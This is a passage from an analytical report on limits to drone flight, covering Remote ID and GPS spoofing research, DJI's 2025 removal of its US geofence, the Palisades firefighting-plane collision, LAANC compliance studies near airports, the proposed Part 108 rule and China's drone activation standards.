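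More messages would help. Adding the drone's transmission power to the Remote ID message would also help, increasing the evidence ninefold in the worst case. The best ring of receivers has a radius close to the drone's expected distance from the centre. With only three receivers, the test can never rule out large falsifications by a hovering drone. Dickerson and colleagues have not yet tried the method on real flights, and they assume that the attacker does not vary the transmission power, though a capable one might. The method also needs several receivers within range of the same drone, in a country that has no consolidated receiver network.

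### Flying with messages that may be false

Drones could also plan their routes assuming that some messages are wrong. In *Remote ID Spoofing-Aware Trajectory Planning for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Webb, Bjorkman and colleagues (2026) prefer this to authentication, which they think conflicts with Remote ID's plain-text broadcasts. The conflict seems avoidable, since TBRD's messages stay readable. But their method addresses the false positions that authentication misses.

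In one design, ordinary drones measure the strength of a suspect's signal and send the readings to a ground station. The station estimates where the suspect really is and draws a zone around that position, making the zone larger when the estimate is less certain. Each drone then plans its own route around the zone.

The team simulated deliveries over a square kilometre of city, with one extra drone that broadcast a false position and made no attempt to avoid other drones. They ran each level of traffic 30 times with the new planner and 30 times with one that accepted every message as true. With 16 delivery drones, the delivery drones came within 50 metres of the spoofing drone an average of 0.23 times per run under the new planner and 2.2 times under the other. Close encounters among the delivery drones averaged 6.8 under both.

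There was no gain with four delivery drones. Encounters with the spoofing drone were rare under either planner, and its estimated position was typically off by more than 300 metres, because four receivers are the minimum for the calculation. The error fell to about 64 metres with 16 receivers.

These tests were also run only in simulation, which left out the radio reflections and lost messages that are common in cities. The team skipped the hardest step, detecting the spoofing, by triggering the alert itself five seconds into each run and telling the system which drone to suspect. It also assumed that the identities in the messages were authentic, so the planner would complement a system like TBRD but could not replace it.

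Authentication, signal-strength checks and cautious planning all depend on receiving a message, so an offender who finds forgery too difficult can switch Remote ID off and leave nothing to check.

### When the drone's own position is wrong

A drone can also broadcast a false position when its pilot is honest. Drones normally compute their position from satellite navigation signals, such as those from GPS. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) explains that civilian GPS signals carry no authentication, so a receiver may lock on to a stronger imitation and compute whatever position it implies. If the drone then signs its Remote ID message, the message will be authentic but the position in it will be wrong.

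A geofence fails in the same way. Suppose a drone is 1 kilometre from a runway, inside a closed zone that extends 2 kilometres, but its receiver computes a distance of 3 kilometres. The software uses the correct map, calculates that the drone is a kilometre outside the zone and lets it continue. The opposite error could stop a lawful flight. According to Sharifi and colleagues, most small drones get their position for geofencing only from GPS, so the software has no other source that could reveal the error.

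Small position errors matter less. An offset of up to about 10 metres looks like ordinary GPS error. It could cause collisions in a tightly packed swarm, but it makes little difference at the edge of an airport zone. Remote ID only requires the reported position to be within 100 feet (30 metres) of the true one 95% of the time, and drones have to meet that requirement in design tests, not on every flight.

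Sharifi and colleagues review several defences. The cheapest is to look for oddities in the signal, such as a sudden jump in power. This catches crude attacks, but a careful attacker can evade it by first imitating the real signals and then gradually shifting the position they indicate. A drone can also compare its satellite position with other sensors. Motion sensors work anywhere, but their errors build up within seconds or minutes. Cameras can track the ground below if there is enough light and visible detail. Small, cheap drones often lack the sensors or computing power to make these comparisons well.

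Some consumer drones have become harder to spoof with false GPS signals. *Efficacy of Asynchronous GPS Spoofing Against High Volume Consumer GNSS Receivers* (2022) reports an outdoor test in which the handheld controller of a DJI Mavic 2 Pro accepted a false position but the drone did not. Earlier studies had spoofed DJI drones, and the researchers concluded that the company had fixed the weakness, though they could not find out how. The drone's resistance helps protect the geofence, which depends on the drone's position. Remote ID may still be vulnerable because it also reports the position of the control station. The researchers did not test Remote ID, but if a spoofed controller supplied that position, police would look for the pilot in the wrong place.

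Satellites can also authenticate their signals. Europe's Galileo system began operating an open authentication service in July 2025, using the same delayed-key method as TBRD, although Sharifi and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that satellite signal authentication remained largely unavailable to civilian operators. A drone benefits only if its receiver checks the authentication codes. These codes authenticate the data the satellites send, but the receiver computes its position from when the signals arrive, so an attacker who captures genuine signals and rebroadcasts them late may still be able to shift that position.

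A drone's own pilot may have a reason to falsify its position to get past a geofence. Sharifi and colleagues mostly consider outsiders who try to divert someone else's aircraft. Extra sensors and better receivers are real obstacles to an outsider, but a pilot who wants to enter a closed zone has physical access to the whole drone and can tamper with the sensors as well as the signal.

### What is documented outside research

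Researchers have shown that spoofing satellite signals works on real receivers, both in laboratories and outdoors. There are fewer reports of spoofing in ordinary operations. Sharifi and colleagues cite media and agency reports from 2015 and 2016 that raised concerns about spoofing of US border-protection drones near Mexico. They find that jamming is much more widely documented, during military exercises, near war zones and around sensitive sites. Jamming drowns out satellite signals without substituting false ones. It is easier to notice than spoofing because the drone loses its position altogether and typically hovers, lands or tries to return.

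There is strong evidence that Remote ID signals can be forged. Nothing in the rule prevents it, and Dickerson and colleagues note that anyone can falsify a position with low-cost hardware. Veara and colleagues describe phantom drones, framed owners and disguised smugglers, but they present these as scenarios rather than actual incidents.

Attacks on small drones seldom reach the public databases that record security flaws and attack methods, so it is hard to judge how often false identity or position signals occur. Sharifi and colleagues want a dedicated database for attacks on small drones. Without one, a smuggling flight that broadcasts another drone's identity might be recorded only as smuggling.

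## DJI's geofence and its removal

False satellite signals can defeat a geofence, but the most widely used geofence on civil drones ended in the United States because its manufacturer stopped enforcing it. In 2013, DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the consumer drone market, introduced no-fly zones that its drones would not enter or take off in. On 13 January 2025, it replaced its no-fly zones in the United States with warnings that pilots can dismiss. No law had required DJI to block these flights, and it needed nobody's permission to stop.

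### How the geofence grew

On 26 January 2015, a government employee who had reportedly been drinking crashed a DJI Phantom on the White House grounds. Two days later, Kedmey (2015), in *Drone maker disables flights over Washington D.C. after White House crash*, reported that DJI would release an update to stop its drones flying within 15.5 miles (25 kilometres) of downtown Washington and to add no-fly zones around more than 10,000 airports. DJI called the update mandatory, but most owners could decline it and would miss only later features. The geofence therefore did not meet Anderson's first condition, that the check must always run.

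That August, drones flew close to airliners at New York's John F. Kennedy Airport on three days in a row. Senator Chuck Schumer introduced a bill to require geofencing in every drone sold in America, but it stalled. In November, DJI announced a redesign of its geofence, which Leswing (2015) described in *Why Your Drone Can't Fly Near Airports Anymore*. The drone still compared its GPS position with a map, but the new version added live data from the startup AirMap on temporary flight restrictions, such as those over forest fires. It also let pilots with a legitimate reason unlock some areas after registering with DJI using a phone number and a credit card.

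DJI eventually had several kinds of zone. In the most sensitive places, such as prisons and nuclear power plants, only DJI could lift the block. DJI's *Airport GEO Zones* describes two less strict kinds. An authorisation zone blocked flight by default, but a pilot with a verified account could unlock it without asking anyone. An enhanced warning zone extended another 2 kilometres outwards, where the pilot only had to confirm that they wanted to continue. An authorisation zone would stop a pilot who didn't know about the airport, but a pilot with bad intentions could still unlock it, though investigators could then use the verified account as a starting point.

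The zones also became more precise. According to *DJI Refines Geofencing To Enhance Airport Safety, Clarify Restrictions*, a company announcement carried by EDACafe, the system originally used a circle with a 5-mile radius around each airport, an area of about 79 square miles. The second generation applied its strongest restrictions to a rectangle 1.2 kilometres wide around each runway. DJI also said that professional pilots with authorisation to fly in sensitive locations could now get an unlocking code within 30 minutes.

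The drone slowed and hovered at the edge of a closed zone. If it got inside, it landed automatically, and the pilot could steer it sideways but could not make it climb. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* on a 2021 accident, DJI also surrounded each no-fly zone with a buffer about 66 feet (20 metres) wide. The buffer allowed for errors in the drone's position and for its stopping distance.

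The accident, examined by the NTSB (the US transport accident investigator), happened beside a prison in Young Harris, Georgia, while a pilot was demonstrating a DJI Matrice to a sheriff's office. The pilot did not know about the restricted zone and had set the drone's home point inside the buffer. When he told the drone to return home, it stopped at the edge of the buffer, 56 feet short, and hovered over a vehicle, about 7 feet above the ground. It could not land because of the vehicle or move on because of the buffer, and it did not respond to the manual controls because it was still in return mode. While the pilot held the landing gear and tried to remove the batteries, a propeller cut tendons and nerves in his right hand.

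The NTSB blamed his decision to grab the drone, along with poor planning, and noted that he could have landed it by leaving return mode. But the accident also shows a problem with limits that block a physical machine from acting. A drone stopped by a geofence is still in the air and has to come down somewhere, whereas a file stays as it was when a computer refuses to open it.

### Why DJI stopped blocking flights

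The change began in Europe. According to heise online's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones*, DJI replaced blocking with warnings in the UK, Belgium, France and Germany in January 2024, and in Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg that June. The other countries under EASA were due to follow in January 2025. EU rules allowed this because they require the makers of many drones to provide a warning but leave blocking optional.

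DJI (2025) announced that its flight apps in the United States would show the former no-fly zones as enhanced warning zones and use official FAA data instead of DJI's own maps. In an article defending the decision that same week, the company denied that politics had played any part, although Congress was considering measures that could ban its new products from the American market. DJI said it had planned the American update months earlier and delayed it to make sure it worked.

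DJI removed the geofence partly because of the delays it caused. A pilot who wanted to fly near an airport could get near-immediate permission through LAANC, the FAA's automated system, but then also had to apply to DJI and wait for an employee to review the application and issue an unlocking licence. DJI said that this slowed commercial operators down and was unacceptable for public safety agencies doing lifesaving work. Even the 30-minute service it had once advertised would be slow for a police team looking for a missing child.

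DJI also said that its maps were sometimes wrong by the FAA's standards. It had drawn its airport zones from Annex 14, an International Civil Aviation Organization standard. These zones did not always match the airspace the FAA had closed, so pilots were unsure which map to believe.

DJI's third argument was that regulators hold the operator responsible for a flight and, in more than a decade, had never made geofencing compulsory, choosing Remote ID, LAANC and training instead. DJI added that the European change had produced "no evidence of increased risk", but it gave no figures.

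These reasons do not all support the same change. Replacing the maps with FAA data would have fixed the mismatch even if the drones had kept blocking flights. The delay is a better argument for removing the block, but DJI did not explain why its software could not accept a LAANC approval as an unlocking code. Saving money may also have been a motive. The Verge's *DJI explains why it won't stop drones from flying*, based on an interview with two DJI officials, reports that the company stood to save some staffing costs.

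It is hard to accept DJI's claim that the geofence had "always been an educational - not an enforcement - tool." In 2015, the company said that its drones would "by default, not fly into or take off in" sensitive locations. The geofence also prevented the pilot in Georgia from landing, which a purely educational tool would not have done.

### The critics' reply

Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, was among the critics of the removal. In posts quoted in Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025), he wrote that there was "substantial evidence" that automatic geofencing had contributed significantly to aviation safety. He expected the change to matter most for pilots who knew little about airspace restrictions. A block works best on these pilots because they have no plan for getting around it.

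Tom Adams of DroneShield, which sells counter-drone equipment, agreed with part of DJI's case. He pointed out in Commercial UAV News that the zones had never been a physical barrier. A pilot could take a few extra steps to get an unlocking code, or unlock the zones with software or hardware hacks. The geofence had therefore already failed Anderson's second condition, which requires the check to be tamper-proof.

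But Adams had also seen the geofence work. While protecting restricted airspace, Adams's team had detected DJI drones "dozens and dozens of times" as their pilots switched them off and on again, trying to find out why the motors would not start. Officers used the delay to find the pilot before the drone left the ground. A pilot who can dismiss a warning is in the air within seconds, and a short flight leaves police little time to respond. A refused take-off gives them extra minutes, even if the pilot could eventually have unlocked the drone.

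DJI told journalists that Remote ID now gave the authorities the tools they needed. Adams disagreed, citing the technical limits of Remote ID and probable low compliance among owners of older drones. DJI's argument is weaker still for drones under 250 grams. Engadget notes that the geofence had covered these models too, and that their pilots can switch Remote ID off. Hobbyists also do not have to register them. For these drones, DJI removed the only one of these three limits that did not depend on the pilot's cooperation.

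### The Palisades collision

A DJI drone hit a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles four days before DJI removed its geofence in the United States. The removal therefore did not cause the collision, which happened while the geofence was still supposed to be blocking flights.

*Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2025) describes the crash based on the plea agreement. On 9 January 2025, Peter Tripp Akemann drove to a shopping street in Santa Monica, parked on the top floor of a parking structure and launched a drone to look at the damage from the Palisades fire. He lost sight of the drone after it had flown at least 2,500 metres towards the fire, and it hit a Super Scooper, an aircraft that collects water from the sea and drops it on fires. The government of Quebec had supplied the aircraft, which had a crew of two. The crew landed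 safely, and maintenance staff found a hole of about 3 by 6 inches in the left wing.

The drone was a DJI Mini 3 Pro, according to AIN's *Drone Pilot Who Crashed LA Fire Bomber Sentenced* (2025). The FAA had issued temporary flight restrictions prohibiting drone flights near the fires. DJI's geofence had been able to use such restrictions since its 2015 redesign, so in principle it should have stopped the drone at the boundary.

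In a statement quoted by NBC Los Angeles in *Man agrees to plead guilty in drone collision with Super Scooper* (2025), Akemann's lawyers listed his "reliance" on the geofencing feature "and the failure of that feature" among the mitigating factors.

An outdated map could explain such a failure. An airport zone can stay in the drone's stored map for years, but the drone has to receive each new fire restriction after the FAA issues it. DroneXL (2025), a trade publication, explained that a DJI drone needed an internet connection before the flight to receive new restrictions. Without one, it would check its position against an old map and continue. Gizmodo's *L.A. Man Sentenced to 14 Days in Prison for Accidentally Crashing Drone* reports that the restrictions "had just been put in place" on the day of the collision. If so, a drone last updated the day before would have had no record of them.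 The prosecutors' announcement says only that they were in force when the drone hit the aircraft.

It is also possible that DJI had not yet added the restriction to its system or showed it only as a warning, or that the software malfunctioned. The prosecutors did not say in their announcement whether the drone had received the restriction, and no other public information appears to confirm or refute the lawyers' claim. The flight data might settle the question. Investigators of the accident in Georgia used that drone's logs to determine where the home point was and when the app displayed its warning.

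If Akemann did rely on the geofence, the case shows a side effect of limits that block flight. A pilot whose drone has always been stopped from entering closed airspace may stop checking for restrictions and take the absence of a block as permission. If the geofence's map is out of date, that pilot may then fly into closed airspace. This partly supports DJI's emphasis on the operator's responsibility, though a warning based on the same outdated map would have failed too.

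### How investigators found the pilot

Remote ID may not have helped in this case. Engadget reported that the drone might not have been broadcasting it, and that the FBI said it would have to use "investigative means" to find the pilot. DroneXL reported that agents were trying to trace the owner through manufacturing and registration data. The FBI also published photographs of the drone and asked the public for tips, pictures and video.

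A prosecutor told the court that Akemann did not admit the drone was his until after the FBI had searched his home, according to Courthouse News' *LA County man gets two weeks over drone crash* (2025). His lawyer replied that Akemann had not known about the collision and assumed the drone had failed or hit a tree. He had wanted to see whether a friend's house was still standing. The public accounts do not identify the lead that took the FBI to his home.

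Akemann pleaded guilty to one misdemeanour, unsafe operation of an unmanned aircraft, which carries up to a year in prison. In September 2025, the judge sentenced him to 14 days in prison and 30 days of home detention, and ordered him to pay a $9,500 fine and $147,000 in restitution. The restitution covered repairs to the damaged plane and the rent Los Angeles County had paid for it during the four days it was out of service. Prosecutors had asked for 30 days in prison and the defence for none. The judge said that deterring others required time in custody, even for a misdemeanour.

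This is about as well as an advisory limit can work. Investigators identified the pilot of a very light drone, and a court imposed a penalty that other pilots would notice. But most incursions don't damage an aircraft, draw national attention or lead to an FBI investigation. The case also took eight months, and the damaged aircraft missed four days of a major fire. The manager of Quebec's air service told the court that a strike on an engine or the cockpit windshield could have caused a fatal crash.

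### Did incursions rise after the removal?

The A50 study, which recorded Remote ID signals in Indiana and Florida, stopped collecting data two months before DJI's change, so *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* describes the effect as unknown. Its section on geofencing and temporary flight restrictions still predicts that the removal will "likely increase incursions" into temporarily restricted airspace, critical infrastructure and other protected areas. The prediction is based on the large number of DJI drones in use and evidence that drones were already flying over restricted places such as prisons.

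The second ground can support either side, because the study recorded those flights while the geofence was still active. In Terre Haute, for example, one drone took off from a fast-food restaurant and flew over a federal prison and then a county jail. On 24 July 2024, the receivers also detected two DJI drones in Indianapolis inside a temporary restriction for a VIP visit. The team suspected that police were flying at least one of them, which the restriction allowed. The other concerned the team more because it had a poor view of the protected site and so did not seem to be there for security. Each pilot might have unlocked the drone, or the drone might never have received the restriction. The FAA had issued the final version of the notice that morning, less than two hours before it took effect, to correct the times in an earlier version.

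These flights show that the geofence let some drones through, but not how many it stopped, because the receivers had no flight to record when the geofence kept a drone's motors from starting.

Wildfire figures are more recent, but they can't isolate the effect of DJI's change either. In *Busy airspace*, an article for the US Forest Service, Avitt (2026) reports 218 drone sightings over active wildfires in 2025, against 125 over seven years. But 184 of the 218 came from the Palisades and Eaton fires, which began about a week before DJI's change. The FBI had already counted well over ten unauthorised drones in the first few days. After the collision, a task force began using equipment that detects a drone as soon as someone switches it on, and the task force made 49 detections and intercepts in one day. Many of the extra sightings may therefore reflect better detection.

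Without those two fires, 2025 had 34 sightings, compared with a seven-year average of about 18. The increase is consistent with the critics' prediction, but it could also reflect more drones in private hands, more fires near towns or more careful reporting. The Forest Service also suspects that its counts are too low.

Some pilots have flown past warnings since the geofence was removed. In July 2025, Mitchell Parsons Hughes flew an unregistered drone over a baseball stadium in Georgia during a temporary restriction, despite warnings on the controller, according to DroneDJ's *Feds charge drone pilot after MLB stadium no-fly violation*. The warnings made it harder for him to claim he didn't know about the restriction. He pleaded guilty to knowingly violating it and received six months of probation and a $500 fine.

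The FBI investigated a hobbyist who had flown a DJI drone close to the Pentagon and over the Washington Navy Yard, Forbes reported in *FBI Investigates DJI Drone Flight Over Washington Navy Base* (2026). The pilot, a former military staffer, told police that he liked to post scenic footage. Both places are well inside the zone that DJI drew around the capital in 2015. Enforcing that zone in the drone's software would probably have prevented this flight, since a pilot looking for scenery has little reason to hack the software. But a few cases cannot show how often such flights happen, and similar flights happened before 2025.

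No published data isolate the effect of the removal, so DJI's claim of no added risk and the critics' forecast of more incursions are both largely untested. Better evidence should be possible, because DJI made the change in different countries at different times. Researchers could compare incursions in Germany and France, where DJI removed the block in January 2024, with those in EU countries that kept it for another year. They could also put receivers back at the A50 sites.

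### A limit that one company controlled

The FAA did not oppose the removal and told Hunterbrook that it "does not require geofencing from drone manufacturers" (*China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports*). Airports, prisons and fire services had benefited from the geofence for years, but they had no contract with DJI and no say in the decision. Because DJI dominates the market, its update could remove the block from most drones in use. DJI (2025) announced in November that it would also turn all its remaining no-fly zones in international markets into warnings.

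DJI's incentives had also changed. In 2015, it faced a Senate bill and alarming headlines. Kevin Pomfret, a drone lawyer, told Leswing that the industry was responding to calls from regulators and might hope to hold off "draconian legislation". Adams, too, considers the geofence a sound business decision, because drones that cause hazards are bad for sales. By 2025, the FAA had its own rules and the threat of compulsory geofencing had faded. Most of the safety benefit went to people who had never bought a drone, while DJI still paid staff to review unlocking requests and its customers still complained about the wait.

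The voluntary geofence may have made a compulsory one less likely. When Schumer's bill stalled, Leswing suggested that it might not matter, since the industry seemed to want to deal with the problem itself. That view was reasonable while DJI's interests matched the public's, but relying on the industry left the United States with no rule requiring geofences when those interests diverged.

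## Automated flight permissions near airports

Since DJI replaced its no-fly zones with warnings, the main limit on flying a drone near an American airport has been the need for FAA permission. Pilots need it to fly in controlled airspace, the airspace around airports that air traffic controllers manage. Many can get it almost immediately through the Low Altitude Authorization and Notification Capability (LAANC). The FAA began rolling out LAANC nationwide for commercial pilots in April 2018 and opened it to hobbyists in July 2019.

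### How a request works

Suppose a commercial drone pilot wants to photograph a roof near an airport from 150 feet. The pilot opens an app from one of the private companies the FAA has approved, marks the house and enters the height and times. The software looks up the house on the FAA's facility map, a grid over controlled airspace. According to the FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Facility Maps*, each square covers about a quarter of a square mile in most of the country. Local air traffic staff set a ceiling for each square after reviewing how crewed aircraft arrive and depart. At Daytona Beach in Florida, the ceilings range from zero to 400 feet.

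If the ceiling over the house is 200 feet, the requested altitude is within the limit. The software also checks for temporary flight restrictions and other notices, and the pilot can receive approval in "near-real time", according to the FAA's *UAS Data Exchange (LAANC)*. The pilot does not normally have to tell the control tower.

A request for 250 feet would have to go to the airport's controllers, who could approve it after further safety analysis. But Hegranes, the founder of the LAANC supplier Aloft, reports that most such requests expire unanswered. Suppliers must cancel a request if the controllers have not decided 24 hours before the planned start. Some airports respond much better than others. Austin, for example, approved 78.5% of such requests submitted through Aloft.

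A drone can still take off after LAANC refuses a request or the request expires. LAANC works "at the operational planning stage", according to the FAA's *Chapter 12. National Programs*. It sends its answer to the pilot and has no connection to the drone's motors. In Anderson's terms, LAANC supplies the list of permitted actions but no reference monitor to enforce it. The FAA also relies on the pilot when it withdraws a permission, because it cancels an approved flight by telephoning the number on the request.

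Pilots who want to comply can still break the rules by mistake. In a confidential safety report summarised by NASA, a commercial pilot described flying too high because the LAANC app showed a different maximum height from the authorisation.

### Daytona Beach in 2019

Before the rollout, the FAA estimated that LAANC would cut noncompliant flights by at least 30%, leading to 450 fewer safety reports over six months. *Evaluating LAANC Utilization & Compliance for Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems in Controlled Airspace* (Wallace, Robbins and colleagues, 2020) lists the drone sightings reported to the FAA each month. Sightings fell about 5%, from 1,235 in the first half of 2018 to 1,171 in the first half of 2019, but they are a poor measure of compliance.

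The team therefore compared permissions with actual flights near Daytona Beach International Airport. They used an AeroScope, a receiver that picks up the communication signals of DJI drones but not those of other makes. It ran for 30 days in August and September 2019, with a break while the team protected it from Hurricane Dorian. (A separate study by the same university, Embry-Riddle, detected 73 DJI drones making 192 flights near the airport over 13 days.)

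The AeroScope detected 271 flights within the facility map. The team could match only 19 of them, or 7%, to a LAANC approval for the same square and time. The study did not establish that the other 93% lacked permission, although Embry-Riddle's *Most Drones in Controlled Airspace Lack FAA Approval* presented them that way.

Some of the 252 unmatched flights may have been lawful. A pilot could have held a manual approval covering every square on the map, or a separate FAA waiver. Of the 94 LAANC approvals active during the study, 29 were processed manually, and a few wide-area approvals among them could account for many flights. A pilot with permission for one square might also have launched from the next one.

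The matching could also make compliance look better than it was. LAANC does not tie an approval to a particular drone, so the team counted a flight as approved if any approval covered its square and time, even one that belonged to someone else. Approvals typically lasted an hour and detected flights about five minutes, so an unapproved flight could easily fall within another operator's approval.

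The team found clearer evidence of a problem with height. Ninety-three flights (34.3%) went above the ceiling for their square, 39 of them by less than 100 feet. The researchers considered these smaller excesses unlikely to be a serious hazard because crewed aircraft must usually stay at least 500 feet up. That reasoning is weaker close to a runway, where aircraft fly lower to land and take off. Another 41 flights rose above 500 feet, including three above 1,500 feet.

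The study began only three weeks after hobbyists gained access to LAANC. Until shortly before then, they had been allowed to fly near an airport if they notified it first, and Wallace and colleagues suggest that many may still have been following the old rule. Those pilots needed to be told about the change. LAANC could do less about deliberate offenders, and the researchers quote a legal commentary's complaint that it "doesn't stop the rogue operators".

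### The A50 study in 2023 and 2024

ASSURE, the FAA-backed university alliance that produced the A50 study, later made the same comparison at three airports using Remote ID receivers, which were not limited to DJI drones. Between November 2023 and November 2024, the airports issued 4,464 LAANC approvals, all but 42 of them automatic.

| Airport | Flights detected within the map | Matched to a LAANC approval | Flights above the ceiling | Messages sent from above the ceiling |
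|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columbus, Indiana | 409 | 19% | 53.3% | 71.6% |
| Daytona Beach, Florida | 335 | 53% | 48.1% | 88.6% |
| Terre Haute, Indiana | 376 | 32% | 26.3% | 38.2% |

Overall, about a third of the 1,120 flights matched an approval. At Daytona Beach, the share rose from 7% in the earlier study to 53%. Some of that increase is probably real, because the airport issued about 257 approvals a month, compared with 94 in the 30 days of the earlier study. But more approvals also mean more chance matches, and the two studies used different equipment.

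ASSURE labels the remaining flights "unable to validate". Some of their operators may have had a certificate of authorisation or another approval outside LAANC. Near Daytona Beach, for example, the receivers picked up student training flights and surveys of an Amazon construction site. Organisations that fly repeatedly in one place have good reason to get a standing permission, though the study did not check whether these operators had one.

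Other evidence makes it unlikely that paperwork explains everything. LAANC approvals clustered at the edges of the maps, where ceilings are generally higher, while the detected flights clustered closer to the airports. Flights also varied much more by season than approvals did. The researchers suspect that hobbyists account for this seasonal difference, because commercial pilots fly more regularly and obtain most of the approvals. If so, hobbyists may be less likely to ask for permission.

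Across the three airports, 478 flights (43%) also went above the ceilings. A controller can approve a higher flight through further coordination, but only 42 LAANC approvals in the whole period had gone through that process. Unless a few of those approvals covered a great many flights, most pilots who exceeded a ceiling either had permission from outside LAANC or had none. The study cannot distinguish between these two cases.

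Few of these flights seem to have attracted attention. The FAA's sightings database contained 28 reports around the three airports over almost ten years, and their locations did not closely match the places where the receivers detected the most drones. An airport that relied on sightings to judge whether pilots stayed below its ceilings would miss nearly all the flights above them.

### What the 58% in the A83 report counts

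A83, the successor to the A50 study, covers many more places, with 166 sensors at 64 locations according to DroneXL (2026). A83's first annual report also gives national LAANC figures, which Unmanned Airspace's *DJI drones account for more than 96% of US operations* reproduces. Pilots received 688,716 authorisations from January to November 2025, or about 2,060 a day. That was 9.2% more than in the same months of 2024, and commercial pilots received 73% of them.

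The report also found that 58.0% of drone operations were above the applicable ceiling and 42.0% were below it. These percentages add up to 100, so they must cover only the 39.1% of detected operations that took place inside the facility maps. The other 60.9% took place outside the maps, where there is no ceiling. Operations above a ceiling were therefore about 23% of all detected operations.

It is less clear what counts as an "operation". DroneXL treats the figure as a share of flights. But it also says that 58.2% of flights stayed within a tenth of a nautical mile of the pilot, and Unmanned Airspace attributes that figure to "collected telemetry data", which here means individual Remote ID messages. A long flight sends many more messages than a short one, so it counts for much more. The ceiling figure may well have been calculated the same way.

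The share of drone activity above the ceilings depends heavily on whether it is measured in flights or messages. In the A50 data, 43% of flights went above a ceiling, but 62% of messages came from above one, mainly because the flights that went too high sent more messages on average. If the 58.0% in A83 counts messages, drones spent slightly less of their flying time above the ceilings than in A50. If it counts flights, the share that went too high was much larger than in A50, though the rise might come from the choice of locations, since A50 covered only three airports.

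DroneXL calls the figure a compliance problem and says DJI's geofence "used to prevent exactly these kinds of incursions". The A50 results count against the claim about the geofence, because before DJI removed it, about half of the flights at Columbus and Daytona Beach went above the ceiling.

### How many flights were unauthorised?

None of these studies shows what share of flights lacked permission. Comparing a flight's height with the mapped ceiling does not show whether it had permission, because pilots can get special approval to fly above the ceiling and, as the FAA tells them, still need authorisation to fly at or below it. The published accounts of A83 give no figure for flights without permission, and ASSURE's *Analyze Drone Traffic* describes the findings as preliminary and mentions problems with data quality.

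The closest available figures are the shares of flights that A50 could not match to LAANC: 81% at Columbus, 68% at Terre Haute and 47% at Daytona Beach. As in the 2019 study, other permissions and chance matches could distort these figures in either direction. They also leave out drones that weren't broadcasting Remote ID, whose pilots may be the least likely to have asked for permission.

A better estimate would require the FAA to compare detected flights with all the permissions it has issued, including certificates and waivers. Including the drone's Remote ID serial number in each LAANC request would also help, because researchers could then check whether the approval belonged to the drone they had detected. Police could do the same during a flight. A pilot could still give a false number or someone else's, but the change would remove most of the uncertainty about ordinary pilots, who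 make up most of the traffic.

### The proposed rule for flights beyond the pilot's sight

LAANC mostly gives permission one flight at a time. Operators generally need a waiver to fly drones beyond the pilot's sight, for example to deliver parcels or inspect long pipelines. The FAA's proposed rule, Part 108, would replace these case-by-case waivers with standing approvals for organisations.

According to Hernandez's *Building the Bridge to the Autonomous Sky*, the August 2025 proposal would require operators to have a permit for lower-risk work such as surveying and a certificate for larger or riskier operations. Instead of a single pilot in command, they would appoint a supervisor responsible for safety and compliance and a coordinator to monitor particular flights. The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that operators would also need approval for the area before flying there and would normally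 have to stay below 400 feet. Some staff would have to pass government security checks, according to DLA Piper (2025), another law firm.

A companion rule, Part 146, would regulate third-party services that support these flights (AIN, 2026). Traffic-management services can compare the planned routes of different companies' drones and warn when a drone leaves its route. LAANC checks a request against a map before the flight, but these services could keep checking after take-off. If the final rule makes participation a condition of operating, a company that flew without the service would violate the terms of its approval.

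Such a condition would still be an advisory limit unless the drone's software refused to take off without an accepted flight plan. Even so, it could work well on delivery companies, which have much more at stake than a hobbyist with a borrowed drone. They have named managers, expensive fleets and an approval they need to operate, so the FAA could easily find them and give them a reason to comply.

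More automation would also change whom the permissions limit. Hernandez, who researches drones for emergency response, objects that the proposal assumes near-total autonomy and neglects missions in which people and drones work together. During a wildfire, for example, a drone might follow a planned grid while a person redirects it in response to the ground crew. A permission that covers only the original plan could delay a useful change, but one that allows any change would be a weak limit.

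The final rule was still under White House review on 3 December 2026, four days before the deadline set by Congress (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). An earlier deadline of 2 April, set by an executive order, had already passed. The FAA sent the rule for review on 10 July, but its contents were not public that month (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*), so the requirements for operators and traffic services may differ from the proposal.

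One disputed provision would require some crewed aircraft to give way to drones if the crewed aircraft do not broadcast their position. The FAA reopened public comment on it in January 2026. Ryan reports that GAO later found gaps in the FAA's plans for preventing collisions between drones and crewed aircraft.

Part 108 would leave most of today's drone traffic unchanged. In the A83 data, 92.6% of operations took place within half a nautical mile of the operator, usually close enough to keep the drone in sight. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* describes Part 108 as a complement to the existing rules for small drones, so a pilot photographing a roof near an airport would still request permission through LAANC.

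## China's rule that unregistered drones must not fly

In the United States, a drone can take off even if its owner has never registered it. China set out to prevent this with two mandatory national standards, in force since 1 May 2026. Under GB 46761-2025, a drone must be unable to fly until its owner has registered it under their real name and activated it, and after it has been deactivated. Under GB 46750-2025, a drone must report its identity, position and speed throughout the flight. The regulator summarised the standards as dealing with "who is allowed to fly" and "who is flying", according to China Daily's *China announces two mandatory national standards for civil drones* (2025).

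The State Council and the Central Military Commission had already made registration compulsory in their national drone regulations, *无人驾驶航空器飞行管理暂行条例* (国务院、中央军事委员会, 2023), which took effect in January 2024. Sixth Tone's *China Mandates Registration, Real-Time Tracking for Civilian Drones* (2025) reports that the number of registered drones nearly doubled in 2024 to more than 2.1 million and that, according to the authorities, illegal flights also surged. It attributes weak enforcement to limited public awareness, cumbersome approval procedures and the wide availability of tools for modifying drones.

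### From purchase to take-off

Someone who buys a new camera drone first enters their identity, the drone's model and serial number, and its intended use in the national registry. They then start the activation process on the drone or its controller. According to a draft translation of the first standard, *Registration and activation requirements for civil unmanned aircraft* (2025) from China's market regulator, SAMR, the drone system then contacts the manufacturer's server, which looks up the drone in the registry. The registry returns "normal", "canceled" or "no record", and the manufacturer activates the drone only if the result is "normal". Manufacturers can also build drones that contact the registry directly.

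The standard exempts simple flying toys, model aircraft that cannot hold their height and position automatically, and drones run by the police, customs and emergency services. But it covers products sold as toys or models that perform like ordinary drones, so a manufacturer cannot avoid the standard by calling a drone a toy or model.

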